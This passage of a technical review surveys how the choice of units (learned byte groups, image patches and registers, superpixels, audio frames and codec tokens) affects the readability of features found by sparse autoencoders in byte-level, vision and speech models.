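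*SOMBRERO* (2026) judges boundaries by a different standard: whether they fall on bytes that are hard to predict. As a control, it shifts all the boundaries along the text together, keeping their number and spacing the same. The real boundaries fell on hard-to-predict bytes more often than the shifted ones did, and models in which this tendency was stronger also performed better.

The two findings are compatible. The first letter of a word is often hard to predict, so boundaries based on difficulty will often fall between words. But they will also split "George" after the "G" and leave a whole surname attached to the first name when the context makes the surname obvious. It is probably safer to treat a learned group as a stretch of text easy to continue once begun, and to check separately whether it is a word.

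### Changing the boundaries and keeping the knowledge

Bolmo's groups come from a subword tokenizer, so they don't show which units a byte-level model would form on its own. Kim found that a similar conversion of the language model Qwen3-8B kept at least 97 percent of the original tokenizer's token boundaries in each of 18 languages.

However, a converted model is useful for a different comparison. In the first stage of Bolmo's training, the main layers stay frozen while the local encoder is trained to give them inputs that reproduce Olmo 3's state after four layers. An autoencoder trained on a later layer of Olmo 3 should therefore work on Bolmo at this stage with little change. In the second stage, all the weights can change. Running the same autoencoder afterwards would help show how access to bytes affects the features, although researchers would need to compare Bolmo with a subword model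 trained further on the same text.

In *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, Haltiuk (2026) goes further and proposes changing a trained model's boundaries without changing the probabilities it assigns to bytes. Bolmo's output makes this conceivable because each probability covers both a byte and a boundary decision. Suppose the model gives "r" a probability of 0.5 without a boundary and 0.3 with one. Training could hold the total of 0.8 fixed while shifting probability between the two.

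Haltiuk outlines two experiments:

- Train one Bolmo model to imitate another's next-byte probabilities, then check whether it gains the other model's abilities and keeps its own boundaries.
- Hold a model's next-byte probabilities fixed while retraining the parts that place its boundaries.

Haltiuk has not reported either experiment, so the idea is still a hypothesis. The preliminary measurements show that Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from those of the original tokenizer. This suggests that a model can easily learn a given set of boundaries, but not that it could later switch to another set without losing anything. Haltiuk expects the second experiment to be harder than it sounds, because new boundaries change what the global model receives.

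If it worked, it would come close to the ideal interpretability experiment, which would compare models that have the same knowledge but group their input differently. The global model might still have to adapt to its new inputs, so researchers would need a control model given the same amount of extra training with its old boundaries.

### Features at the finest granularity

None of this work shows whether the features inside a byte-level language model are readable. A single literature search found no sparse autoencoders trained on such models, though it could easily have missed some. This report therefore has no published result to compare with the many studies of subword models.

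The nearest evidence comes from biology, where many models give every symbol its own token. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull et al., 2025) studies p-IgGen, a 17-million-parameter model that reads antibodies one amino acid at a time. An antibody has six short regions that largely determine what it binds to. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active entries per position. A simple classifier using these entries identified the region of each amino acid with 99 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for a classifier using the model's own neurons.

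The entries were much easier to interpret than the neurons. For one of the six regions, the best-matching entry was active almost only inside that region, while the best-matching neuron was active throughout the sequence with no obvious pattern. Other entries indicated which gene a part of the antibody came from. So the model had interpretable features that span many positions, even though each token was a single symbol.

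However, adding a readable entry's direction to the activations did not reliably make the model produce the matching kind of antibody. A different type of autoencoder, which ranks its entries from general to specific, found directions that steered the model better, but their activation patterns were harder to interpret.

Evo 2, a large DNA model from 2025, provides similar evidence. It uses one token per nucleotide, or "letter" of DNA. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on it and found features for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes and for the boundaries between exons and introns, the parts of a gene's RNA copy that cells keep and remove, respectively.

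These results carry over to text only in part. An amino acid has chemical properties of its own, whereas the letter "b" means almost nothing. Biologists also have detailed catalogues of genes and protein regions, so they can check a feature against an independent label. Antibodies are so similar that the six regions occur in roughly the same places in each one, which makes them easier to identify than a property of text such as irony.

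DNA is also less predictable than English. The H-Nets that Hwang and colleagues trained on the human genome needed about 1.4 bits per nucleotide, out of a maximum of 2, while their one-level H-Net for English needed about 0.75 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8. Much of English spelling is redundant, so many features of a byte-level text model may only track how a word continues. A DNA model has less of this redundancy to represent.

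The studies of p-IgGen and Evo 2 show that readable features can exist when every symbol is a token. They don't show that finer tokens make features more readable, because neither study compared the same model with finer and coarser tokens. For text, a first test could be to train two autoencoders on the plain byte model of Wang and colleagues, one using all positions and the other using only the last byte of each word. If whole-word features were common at the last bytes and rare elsewhere, that would support the idea that the model assembles words at their last bytes.

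## Image patches: size, shape and added tokens

Unlike DNA and protein sequences, photographs don't come in natural units, so the designer of a vision transformer has to impose units on them.

### How patches differ from word pieces

Subword tokens come from a fixed list, so the same ones recur throughout the training text. Image patches aren't drawn from a list, and two photographs almost never contain exactly the same patch. Researchers therefore can't count single-token features in a vision model, or build a lookup table with one row per token as Dooms and Wilhelm did for text. Most vision models also don't predict a next token, so circuit studies need another score, such as the logit of an image class.

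The arbitrary borders between patches also affect which patterns a feature detects. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 hand-labelled features from all layers of three vision transformers. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners but stays off if a patch border cuts the corner in two, so a slight movement of the camera could switch it on or off. A subword tokenizer may split "northeastern" badly, but it usually splits it the same way, while a grid can cut the same object anywhere. Later layers overcome much of this problem; for example, one sixth-layer feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

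Many vision transformers also have a summary token for the whole image. It starts out the same for every image, and attention then adds information about the particular image.

### Why image models look less sparse

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP-B/32, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches that learned to match pictures with captions. The autoencoders had about 500 or more active entries per patch. For GPT-2 Small, autoencoders with comparable explained variance have 12 to 74 per token. Joseph and colleagues suggest four possible explanations:

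- Images may contain more information per position than text does.
- Patches may simply be large. CLIP-B/32 has 50 positions for a whole picture, whereas GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens.
- Patches and the summary token may need different numbers of entries.
- Researchers developed autoencoder training for language models, and it may not suit images.

In the calculation given for the patch-size explanation, an image with 500 entries at each of 50 positions has 25,000 activations. Spread over the 1,024 positions of a full GPT-2 context, that is about 24 per position, well within GPT-2's range. This resembles converting L0 per token to L0 per byte, but pixels and bytes have no common unit, so the calculation has to assume that one image is equivalent to one full GPT-2 context.

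That assumption is hard to defend. The limit of 1,024 tokens is an engineering choice and has nothing to do with how much a picture contains. Other choices give very different answers:

| Text treated as equivalent to one picture | Tokens | Image activations per text token |
|---|---|---|
| A caption | 20 | 1,250 |
| A paragraph | 100 | 250 |
| A page | 500 | 50 |
| A full GPT-2 context | 1,024 | 24 |

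An image would have to be equivalent to about 340 to 2,080 tokens to match GPT-2's 12 to 74. This is possible, but the measurements don't show it, and most of the captions CLIP learned from are far shorter.

Adding up activations also counts repeats of the same feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that many patches carry similar features, so a feature for blue sky might be counted twenty times in one photograph. Text has repeats too. Comparing the number of distinct features per picture and per passage would be better, though it would still require a rule for how much text to use.

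Joseph and colleagues make a similar conversion for an autoencoder trained on the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. The autoencoder has 122,631 active entries for the summary token alone. They divide this total by the number of patches, which gives 479 per patch, and by the length of a text sequence, which gives about 120 per token. They consider the second figure in line with language models, but it is still well above 74.

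Other results from CLIP show that patch size can't be the whole explanation. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports more active entries for patches near the centre of the picture than near the edge, although all patches have the same area. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so content is the likely reason. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a preliminary study of a larger CLIP model, fixed the number of active entries at 32 everywhere and found the outer patches easier to reconstruct.

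The summary token shows this even more clearly, because it covers no pixels. In the autoencoders Joseph and colleagues trained on all positions, its L0 is 40 after the first layer, 321 after the seventh and 1,189 after the last. All three autoencoders have the same sparsity penalty and an overall explained variance close to 98 percent. A position's L0 evidently depends heavily on the information attention has moved there.

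The figure of 500 also depends on how accurately the researchers wanted the autoencoders to reproduce their input. Among the autoencoders trained only on patches, the one for the eleventh layer explains 72 percent of the variance with 89 active entries, while those for the layers just before and after it explain 99 percent with 855 and 829. The patches are the same size in all three layers, and the ninefold difference in active entries probably comes mostly from a much stronger sparsity penalty in the eleventh. That difference is about as large as the one between CLIP and GPT-2 that the four explanations are meant to account for.

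### Comparing patch sizes

If the number of activations per picture were constant, a model with 16-pixel patches and 197 positions would have about 127 active entries per position instead of 500. Two literature searches found no later study that tests this by varying patch size alone and measuring how sparse the features are.

Researchers vary patch size for other purposes. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) describes experiments in which smaller patches steadily improved classification, segmentation and object detection. Stretching the coarse tokens into a longer sequence helped much less, so the gain came from finer detail and not just from more positions. The paper also describes FlexiViT, a single vision transformer trained to accept a range of patch sizes. It would suit the missing experiment well, because researchers could apply autoencoders to one set of weights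 and change only the patch size.

The closest existing comparison is between two versions of a large CLIP model, both with 14-pixel patches. One takes images 224 pixels wide and divides them into 256 patches. The other takes them at 336 pixels and uses 576 patches, so each patch covers less than half as much of the scene. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained autoencoders on both, with about 30 active entries per patch. The autoencoders left 17.6 percent of the variance unexplained in the coarser version and 11.5 percent in the finer one, as the patch-size explanation predicts, but the finer version also had extra training at the higher resolution. A smaller CLIP model with only 196 patches had 9.9 percent unexplained, less than either large version, so model size or some other difference can outweigh the number of patches.

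Models with nearly the same patch size can also differ a lot in how understandable their features are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed people nine pictures that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps of where it responds, and asked them to click where it would respond in a new picture. They call the score localizability, and 50 is chance:

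| Model | Patch side (pixels) | Localizability |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 16 | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 16 | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 16 | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 16 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 16 | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 14 | 71.0 |

Five of the six models have identical patches, but their scores range from 71.4 to 86. Locality, meaning how narrowly a feature's heat map concentrates on one part of the picture, predicted the score with a correlation of 0.91, while accuracy on standard vision tasks didn't predict it. The score and locality both rely on heat maps made by the same method, though for different pictures, which may inflate the correlation. But locality also had a correlation of 0.82 with how closely different people's written descriptions of a feature agreed, and those descriptions don't depend on where anyone clicked. Six models are too few to be sure, but training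 seems to affect locality even when the grid stays the same. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored well above DINOv2.

### Features that respond far from their cause

A feature can also be active at a patch that doesn't contain what the feature represents. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". It responds when spilled pills and a frowning face appear in the same picture, but in one such picture it is most active at a patch of bare floor.

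Han and colleagues found such causes by tracing a feature's activation back through the layers to the patches that contributed to it. To check the results, they started with a blank image and added patches in order of estimated contribution. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where the feature had been most active. Tracing helped a little even for features that are active at the same patches that cause them to activate.

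Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before the ninth layer, features separated from their cause were rare and active only at the summary token. Their share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22, near the end of the network, where they included abstract features such as "three" and "knight in armour". Han and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which features count as separated is subjective.

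Ro and colleagues measure something similar automatically. They enlarge a picture slightly and take two crops, one shifted a single patch down and to the right. Most patches in the two crops contain the same pixels and differ only in their position and surroundings. A feature that responds to fur should activate on the same fur in both crops. They calculate how far the feature's activation would have to move to turn one crop's activation map into the other's, divide that distance by the diagonal of the shared area, and average the result over the five pictures that activate the feature most.

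For the CLIP model with a 14 by 14 grid of patches, the crops share a 13 by 13 area with a diagonal of 18.4 patches, so a feature whose entire activation moved five patches would score 0.27. Ro and colleagues set the cut-off for this model at 0.14, or about 2.6 patches, and call features above it global and the rest local. Of the model's 24,576 features, 29 percent are global. They chose a different cut-off for each model, based on the shape of its score distribution, so the shares of global features aren't comparable between models.

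To find out what the two groups do, they subtracted each in turn from the patch vectors and trained simple classifiers on the rest. For the same CLIP model, the results were:

| Features removed | Image classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 25.9 |
| Global | 75.5 | 26.0 |
| Local | 64.9 | 11.7 |

Segmentation labels every part of the picture, so it makes sense that it depends on local features. But the local group is also more than twice as large as the global group, and removing more features should do more damage. In the large model with 336-pixel input, removing the local features improved classification from 80.7 to 82.9 percent, so global features can be very informative about the picture as a whole.

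These findings are a problem for the usual way of labelling vision features, which is to look at the patches that activate them most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) labels features this way, and *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) displays a feature's activation as a mask over the picture, as if the mask outlined the concept. Labelling by top patches works for a feature that responds to fur, but for "Despair" it would suggest the label "floor". If the other top patches for "Despair" showed a wall and a bit of sky, the feature would look polysemantic even if it had a single cause.

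Text models also store information away from its source, but in a more predictable place. The meaning of a split word usually ends up at its last piece. Researchers have no such rule for images, because shifting the crop by one patch can move a global feature to another part of the picture. They could apply the shift test first, trust the top patches for features that don't move, and trace the causes of the rest.

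Checking a feature's label on new pictures also helps. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest activations in a large photo collection were on lamps.

### Registers

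Information about the whole picture tends to be concentrated in a few unusual patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2 percent of the patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model were roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers mostly lay in plain background areas. A simple classifier identified a patch's position in the picture 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary vector, but only 22.8 percent of the time from an outlier. In recognising aircraft types, a single outlier vector gave 79.1 percent accuracy and an ordinary one 17.1 percent. The model apparently discarded the local content of unneeded patches and used their vectors to store information about the whole picture.

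Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In models trained with them, the outlier patches disappeared and the attention maps became much cleaner. On one benchmark, a method that finds objects from patch features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 percent with DINOv2 but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but the researchers chose to use four, which adds little to a sequence of 256 patches.

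Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that a model can benefit from registers without being trained with them. They traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons with consistently large activations. They then added a token of zeros to the trained model, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else, which moved the outliers to the new token. In DINOv2, this raised the segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same increase that trained registers produced. Switching the neurons off without moving their output to another token reduced OpenCLIP's classification accuracy by about 20 percent, so the model's performance depends on having the outliers somewhere.

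Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found exceptions. Some small models also have outliers, which Darcet and colleagues had linked to large models. In one DINOv2 model, a patch dominated the attention map even though its vector had an ordinary length, so removing long vectors doesn't guarantee a readable attention map.

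The effect of registers on autoencoder features is less clear. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on the registers and on the outliers, the longest 2.37 percent of patch vectors, in the smallest DINOv2 models. They describe the register features as mostly about objects and other high-level content, and the outlier features as mostly about background and texture. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that outliers store information about the whole image.

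Two problems with the method may explain the disagreement. First, Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest DINOv2 models, so the longest vectors in the smallest model may just be ordinary patch vectors. Second, the labels come from captions of the patches where a feature was most active, so an outlier in a background patch will get a caption about background whatever information it holds.

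Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active register features, which lowered the similarity of the model's output to the original by 48 percent. Removing the corresponding outlier features lowered it by only 0.3 percent. But removing the five least active register features lowered it by 47 percent, so the effect doesn't show that the top features' meanings matter. Their autoencoder for all tokens explained the most variance in the model with registers, but a second measure of reconstruction was better for the model without them.

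Registers would be a simple way to make labelling easier if they kept global information out of the patches, since a feature's top patch would then more often contain its cause. No one appears to have repeated the tests of Han and colleagues or Ro and colleagues with and without registers. Researchers would also need to study the registers themselves. Designers have usually discarded registers at the output, but *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images together, uses them to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks.

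### Tokens that follow the content

Designers can also change the shape of the patches. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) argues that square patches mix different visual concepts in one token, and replaces them with superpixels, connected regions of similar pixels. Ideally, a whisker and the sofa behind it would become separate tokens.

*A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues, 2024) builds superpixels by repeated merging, starting with each pixel as its own region. At each step, every region joins the neighbour it most resembles, with a correction that stops regions from becoming too uneven in size. Four steps give about as many tokens as a grid of 16×16-pixel squares, although the number varies with the picture.

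Irregular regions are harder to turn into vectors than squares are. Aasan and colleagues resize each region's colours to a fixed square and add a description of its position, shape and, optionally, texture. They trained models with superpixels, square patches and random irregular cells, and kept the rest of the architecture standard. The random cells are a control for whether any benefit comes from following the image's content or just from not using squares.

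With the texture description, the superpixel models classified images about as accurately as those with square patches. They did somewhat better on a corrected set of ImageNet labels and worse on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures. Without the texture description, they were less accurate than the square-patch models. They also trained more slowly. The one with the texture description processed 641 images a second, about 19 percent fewer than the fastest square-patch model.

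The main gain for interpretability is in attribution, identifying the parts of an image that a prediction depends on. Aasan and colleagues report significantly more faithful attributions than established explanation methods give, with detail down to single pixels. An attribution map made of square patches can't be finer than the patches, so the better outlines come partly from the token shapes themselves.

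None of this measures whether the features inside the model are sparser or less polysemantic. Superpixels group pixels by appearance, so a zebra could be split into many tokens, while a white cat on a white sofa might share a token with the sofa. Superpixels also complicate activation patching, because their number, shape and position differ between images, whereas patches on the same grid line up. Byte groups vary in a similar way when a model sets their boundaries from context.

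### The effect of weight decay

A training setting unrelated to tokens could also distort a comparison of patches. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes 64 very small vision transformers trained on pictures of traffic signs with different settings. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, mattered most for the autoencoders. When the researchers varied only this setting, they found a sharp threshold near 0.01, below which the autoencoders kept reusing the same small set of features and above which they used a diverse set.

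The weight decay threshold may be different in large models or for more varied pictures. But published vision transformers differ in weight decay as well as patch size, and few interpretability studies control for this difference. For example, a model with 16-pixel patches might have a weight decay of 0.02 and one with 32-pixel patches might have 0.005. If the threshold held for both, the first would have more varied features, and a researcher could easily attribute this to its smaller patches.

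## Audio frames and codec tokens

Speech has natural units, such as individual sounds and words, but the sound wave doesn't mark the boundaries between them. Most audio models therefore split audio into segments of fixed duration, much as vision transformers split images into a grid of patches.

Speech encoders such as Whisper's use about 50 audio frames a second. So does HuBERT, an encoder trained on unlabelled English recordings to fill in hidden stretches. A frame, like an image patch, is a vector with no vocabulary entry.

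Models that generate sound usually need a vocabulary, and a neural audio codec provides one. Its encoder produces one vector per time step and replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. The match is never exact, so a second codebook approximates the error, a third approximates the error that remains, and so on. A decoder adds up the chosen entries and turns the sum back into sound. The codec Mimi has eight codebooks and 12.5 steps per second, so it represents each 80-millisecond step with eight tokens. A codec's granularity therefore depends on both the length of a step and the number of tokens per step.

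### One spoken word

Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, measured speech sounds, or phonemes, in two English sentences. The averages were 82 and 74 milliseconds, with wide variation. Suppose someone says "cat" in 240 milliseconds, with 60 for the k, 120 for the vowel and 60 for the t:

| Tokenization | Length of a step | Steps | What the steps cover |
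|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper or HuBERT frames | 20 ms | 12 | 3 for k, 6 for the vowel, 3 for t |
| Mimi | 80 ms | 3 (24 tokens) | k and some vowel; vowel; some vowel and t |

A frame is much shorter than the sounds and words a researcher would want to name. In a recording where "cat" lasts twelve frames, a feature for the word has to stay active for all twelve, and a feature for its vowel for six. An autoencoder with 50 active dictionary entries per frame would have 600 activations for "cat", many of them probably the same entries repeated across frames. An autoencoder with the same setting would have only 50 activations for "cat" in a text model that reads the word as one token.

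A Mimi step is about as long as a phoneme but often overlaps two. Saloev and colleagues used recordings of speakers reading the same two sentences, and labelled each step with the phoneme that filled most of it. On average, a token from the first codebook occurred with its most common phoneme 89 percent of the time. But a phoneme's most common token covered only about 39 percent of its occurrences, and for sounds such as "s" and "g" the tokens in the two sentences were almost completely different. Saloev and colleagues conclude that a token represents a sound in a particular context. Because every speaker read the same sentences, however, a token may look specific to a phoneme only because it is specific to one place in a sentence.

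### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. Each autoencoder processed just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 40 percent speech, 45 percent music and 15 percent other sounds. Each dictionary has 6,144 entries, eight times the 768 dimensions of the models' vectors. The researchers set the average number of active entries per frame (L0) to $k = 50$, so it isn't a finding about audio.

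They report that over 50 percent of features are stable across random seeds. They counted an entry as stable if some entry in the other dictionary was active on mostly the same frames, meaning that the frames they shared made up more than half of those where either was active. For HuBERT on read speech, the results by layer were:

| Layer | Entries with a match (of 6,144) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
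| 1 | 419 | 7 |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29 |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48 |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70 |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51 |

The headline figure therefore holds only for the later layers, and the share in layer 12 was 30 percent on recordings of everyday sounds. The rule also differs from those used for text models by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, so the percentages aren't comparable. HuBERT and Whisper both have 20-millisecond frames, but only 180 of HuBERT's entries in layer 12 had a match in Whisper, so frame length evidently determines little about which features a model forms.

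To find phoneme features, Aparin and colleagues labeled an entry with a phoneme if it was present in more than half of the frames where the entry was active. On new recordings, at least one active entry had the right label in 92 percent of frames for Whisper and 89 percent for HuBERT. The test is lenient because a frame with around 50 active entries has many chances of a match, and wrong labels don't lower the score.

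In HuBERT's layer 11, one entry is active where speech begins and another where it ends. The researchers found them by averaging the sound in a one-second window around each active frame. For the first entry, most of the energy came after the centre of the window, and for the second, before it. A single frame can't show that speech has just started or is about to stop, so the model must be using the surrounding frames.

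### Erasing a vowel

Aparin and colleagues also report that erasing a concept takes only 19 to 27 percent of the features. They got this range from recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. They removed HuBERT features in order of how well they distinguished the letter "A", retraining a classifier after each removal. After 1,152 features, about 19 percent, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 percent were gone. This gap is evidence that the vowels have partly separate features.

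The numbers depend heavily on the classifier. With standard regularisation, which penalises large weights, removing 3 to 6 percent of the entries was enough. The researchers prefer the stricter test, which uses a classifier without regularisation, because a regularised one may miss information that is still there. However, they had more features than training recordings, which made the unregularised classifier unstable.

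In the reverse experiment, one or two entries were enough to recognise a vowel. So a person could easily find an entry for "A", but switching it off would leave most of the information in place. Aparin and colleagues note that removing only tens of entries can erase a concept such as gender from text autoencoders, and they attribute the difference to redundancy in speech.

### What holds per frame and what needs a whole clip

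The phoneme labels and speech boundaries apply to individual frames, while the vowel experiment and the tests for gender, accent, emotion and background noise classify whole recordings. For whole recordings, the researchers look at what is active over a clip, and this can change the conclusion. Between layers 6 and 7 of Whisper, the share of entries that specialise in speech rose from about 2 to 3.5 percent when they counted active frames, but fell sharply when they counted clips in which an entry was active at least once.

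Counting the clips in which a feature is active also hides how sparse the feature is. A ten-second clip has 500 frames, so a feature active on a random 1 percent of frames would be active somewhere in the clip with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99 percent. Real activations come in runs, which makes the effect smaller, but a rare feature can still look common.

Labelling is difficult for the same reason. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained autoencoders on MusicGen, a transformer that generates music as codec tokens. A single token lasts about 20 milliseconds, which they describe as almost imperceptible, so they averaged each feature over a whole track. They kept features active in 1 to 25 percent of tracks and labelled each one from the ten tracks where it was strongest. This method finds genres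 and instruments, but a feature for the start of a note would be hard to recognise from ten-second examples. Aparin and colleagues instead joined a feature's active frames into two-second pieces for a captioning model. One feature that responds to the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking".

Some interventions work despite the pooling. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used averages over clips to choose entries that predict when Whisper will transcribe speech that isn't there. Adjusting those entries reduced Whisper small's rate of such errors on non-speech recordings from 72.6 to 14.1 percent and slightly lowered its accuracy on real speech.

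### Why EnCodec looks less sparse

Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec, a widely used codec, but left it out because its latent space was "not sufficiently sparse". Their reason was that the number of dictionary entries that were ever active was about the same as the number of dimensions in EnCodec's vectors. For Whisper and HuBERT it was at least twice as large. An autoencoder that uses no more entries than there are dimensions may have learned little more than a new set of axes for the same vectors.

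This could mean that codecs cut sound in a way that makes features harder to separate, but the comparison is confounded. EnCodec was trained to reproduce recordings accurately, including noise and room echo, while Whisper was trained to transcribe and can discard much of that detail. EnCodec's vectors also have only 128 numbers each. The autoencoder's input was the output of EnCodec's encoder, before the codebooks turn it into tokens, so the result isn't direct evidence about codec tokens.

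Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) did get usable features from EnCodec in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*. Between 55 and 95 percent of the entries in the autoencoders' dictionaries were inactive, depending on the settings, compared with 99.3 to 99.9 percent for WavTokenizer, a codec with a single codebook. In a dictionary of 16,384 entries, about 820 are active at 95 percent sparsity and 16 at 99.9 percent. Paek and colleagues didn't match the autoencoders on reconstruction quality, so part of this gap may come from the settings. Despite the lower sparsity, loudness was easier to read from EnCodec's entries than from the other models'. Simple classifiers identified it, in 20 levels, with 56 to 63 percent accuracy from EnCodec's entries and at most 49 percent from the others.

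A better-controlled comparison varies the number of codebooks within EnCodec. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged the codec's vectors over each recording and trained classifiers to tell American from British accents. They compared classifiers that used the full vectors with ones that used only the autoencoder's active entries. At a lower bitrate, EnCodec uses fewer codebooks for each instant. With a dictionary ten times as wide as the vectors, the results were:

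| | 1.5 kbps | 6 kbps | 12 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (F1) with full vectors | 81.1 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Change with 7 active entries | −9.7 | −20.4 | −16.3 |
| Change with 13 active entries | −5.0 | −12.3 | −9.1 |

Accent was clearly easier to capture in a few entries at the lowest bitrate. One reason may be that a codec vector is a sum of codebook entries, and an autoencoder can describe a sum of fewer entries more easily. But the trend doesn't continue from 6 to 12 kbps in these rows, and accent is only one property.

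The same work also ranks codecs by interpretability, but this ranking is less informative because the researchers set the number of active entries in proportion to vector width. At the sparsest setting, EnCodec had 7 active entries, Mimi had 26, and DAC and SpeechTokenizer had 52 each. DAC and SpeechTokenizer ranked as most interpretable, perhaps partly because they had more active entries.

In a sequel with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on single time steps of five codecs. To shift a speaker's apparent gender, age or accent, they changed up to 60 entries, 30 associated with the original group and 30 with the target group. Gender shifted most reliably. The changes also generally made the words harder to recognise and the sound worse, so these entries evidently represent more than the speaker's traits.

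### Text and speech tokens in one model

CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system, allows a more direct comparison because its language model processes word pieces and speech tokens in the same residual stream. Each speech token covers 40 milliseconds. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 50 active entries at every position, text or speech, so they could compare reconstruction quality at the same sparsity. Text positions were mostly easier to reconstruct, by up to 8 percentage points of explained variance in layer 20, but in some early layers the difference was small or slightly reversed.

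Text features were also easier to label. When Gemini, a language model, described features in layer 20 and tested its descriptions on new examples, the AUROC was 0.92 for text features and 0.65 for audio features. But Gemini may process text better than audio, and it received one-second clips, 25 times as long as a single token. The gap in reconstruction is therefore better evidence of a difference inside the model being studied, though text and speech tokens differ in much more than length.

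Some of the audio features were clear anyway, including ones for the sound "k", for "ing" and for laughter. Strengthening a laughter feature raised the probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.02 to 0.79, as judged by a separate classifier.

### Experiments with frame rate

Speech tokenizers range from 50 tokens a second to about five for syllable-like units, according to *Distinctive Feature Codec* (2025). This range would be ideal for testing how granularity affects features, but a search found no studies that vary the frame rate and measure the interpretability of a model's features. *Impact of Frame Rates on Speech Tokenizer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the rate for Mandarin and English and found different effects in the two languages, but it measured speech recognition rather than interpretability.

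The closest study, *Interpreting and Evaluating Dynamic-Rate Speech Codec Boundaries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), concerns the boundaries between tokens. It merged neighbouring steps into tokens of varying length, at average rates of 6.25, 8.33 and 10 a second, and compared their boundaries with those of evenly spaced tokens at the same rate. The pictures of H-Net's byte groups lacked this control. At 6.25 tokens a second, merging similar neighbours raised the match with syllable boundaries from 0.38 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect, but raised the match with phoneme boundaries only from 0.50 to 0.52.

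These results used vectors from an encoder trained for transcription. The same merging rule also tended to find syllables and words in vectors from Whisper's final layer, but in HuBERT's it tended to find phonemes and changes in the sound.

Cutting speech exactly at linguistic boundaries had mixed effects. With one token per syllable, a speech recogniser got 13.9 percent of words wrong in the reconstructed speech, compared with 17.6 percent for evenly spaced tokens at the same rate. With one token per phoneme, it got 7.1 percent wrong, compared with 6.5 percent for evenly spaced tokens. Very long tokens lose detail. At four tokens a second, the spoken language model in *FlexiSLM* (2026) shortened "Space Telescope" to something like "Space Teles".

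### How speech models build words from frames

Speech encoders also combine small units into words, as text models do in detokenization. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, trained a linear probe to predict from a single frame which of 8,217 words the speaker was saying. They tested HuBERT and a similar model, wav2vec 2.0, which both have 12 layers. Accuracy was poor before the transformer layers and peaked at just over 90 percent, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0.

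A probe could identify a word from its sounds alone, so Huo and Dunbar estimated each phoneme's average vector and subtracted it from that phoneme's frames. In HuBERT's layer 9, a phoneme probe's accuracy fell from 86 to 28 percent, but the word probe showed much the same pattern as before. When they instead subtracted averages for sequences of three phonemes, the word probe's accuracy dropped substantially for words of three to six phonemes but stayed well above the baselines in the best layers. A frame in the middle of "cat" therefore carries some information about the whole word beyond its local sounds.

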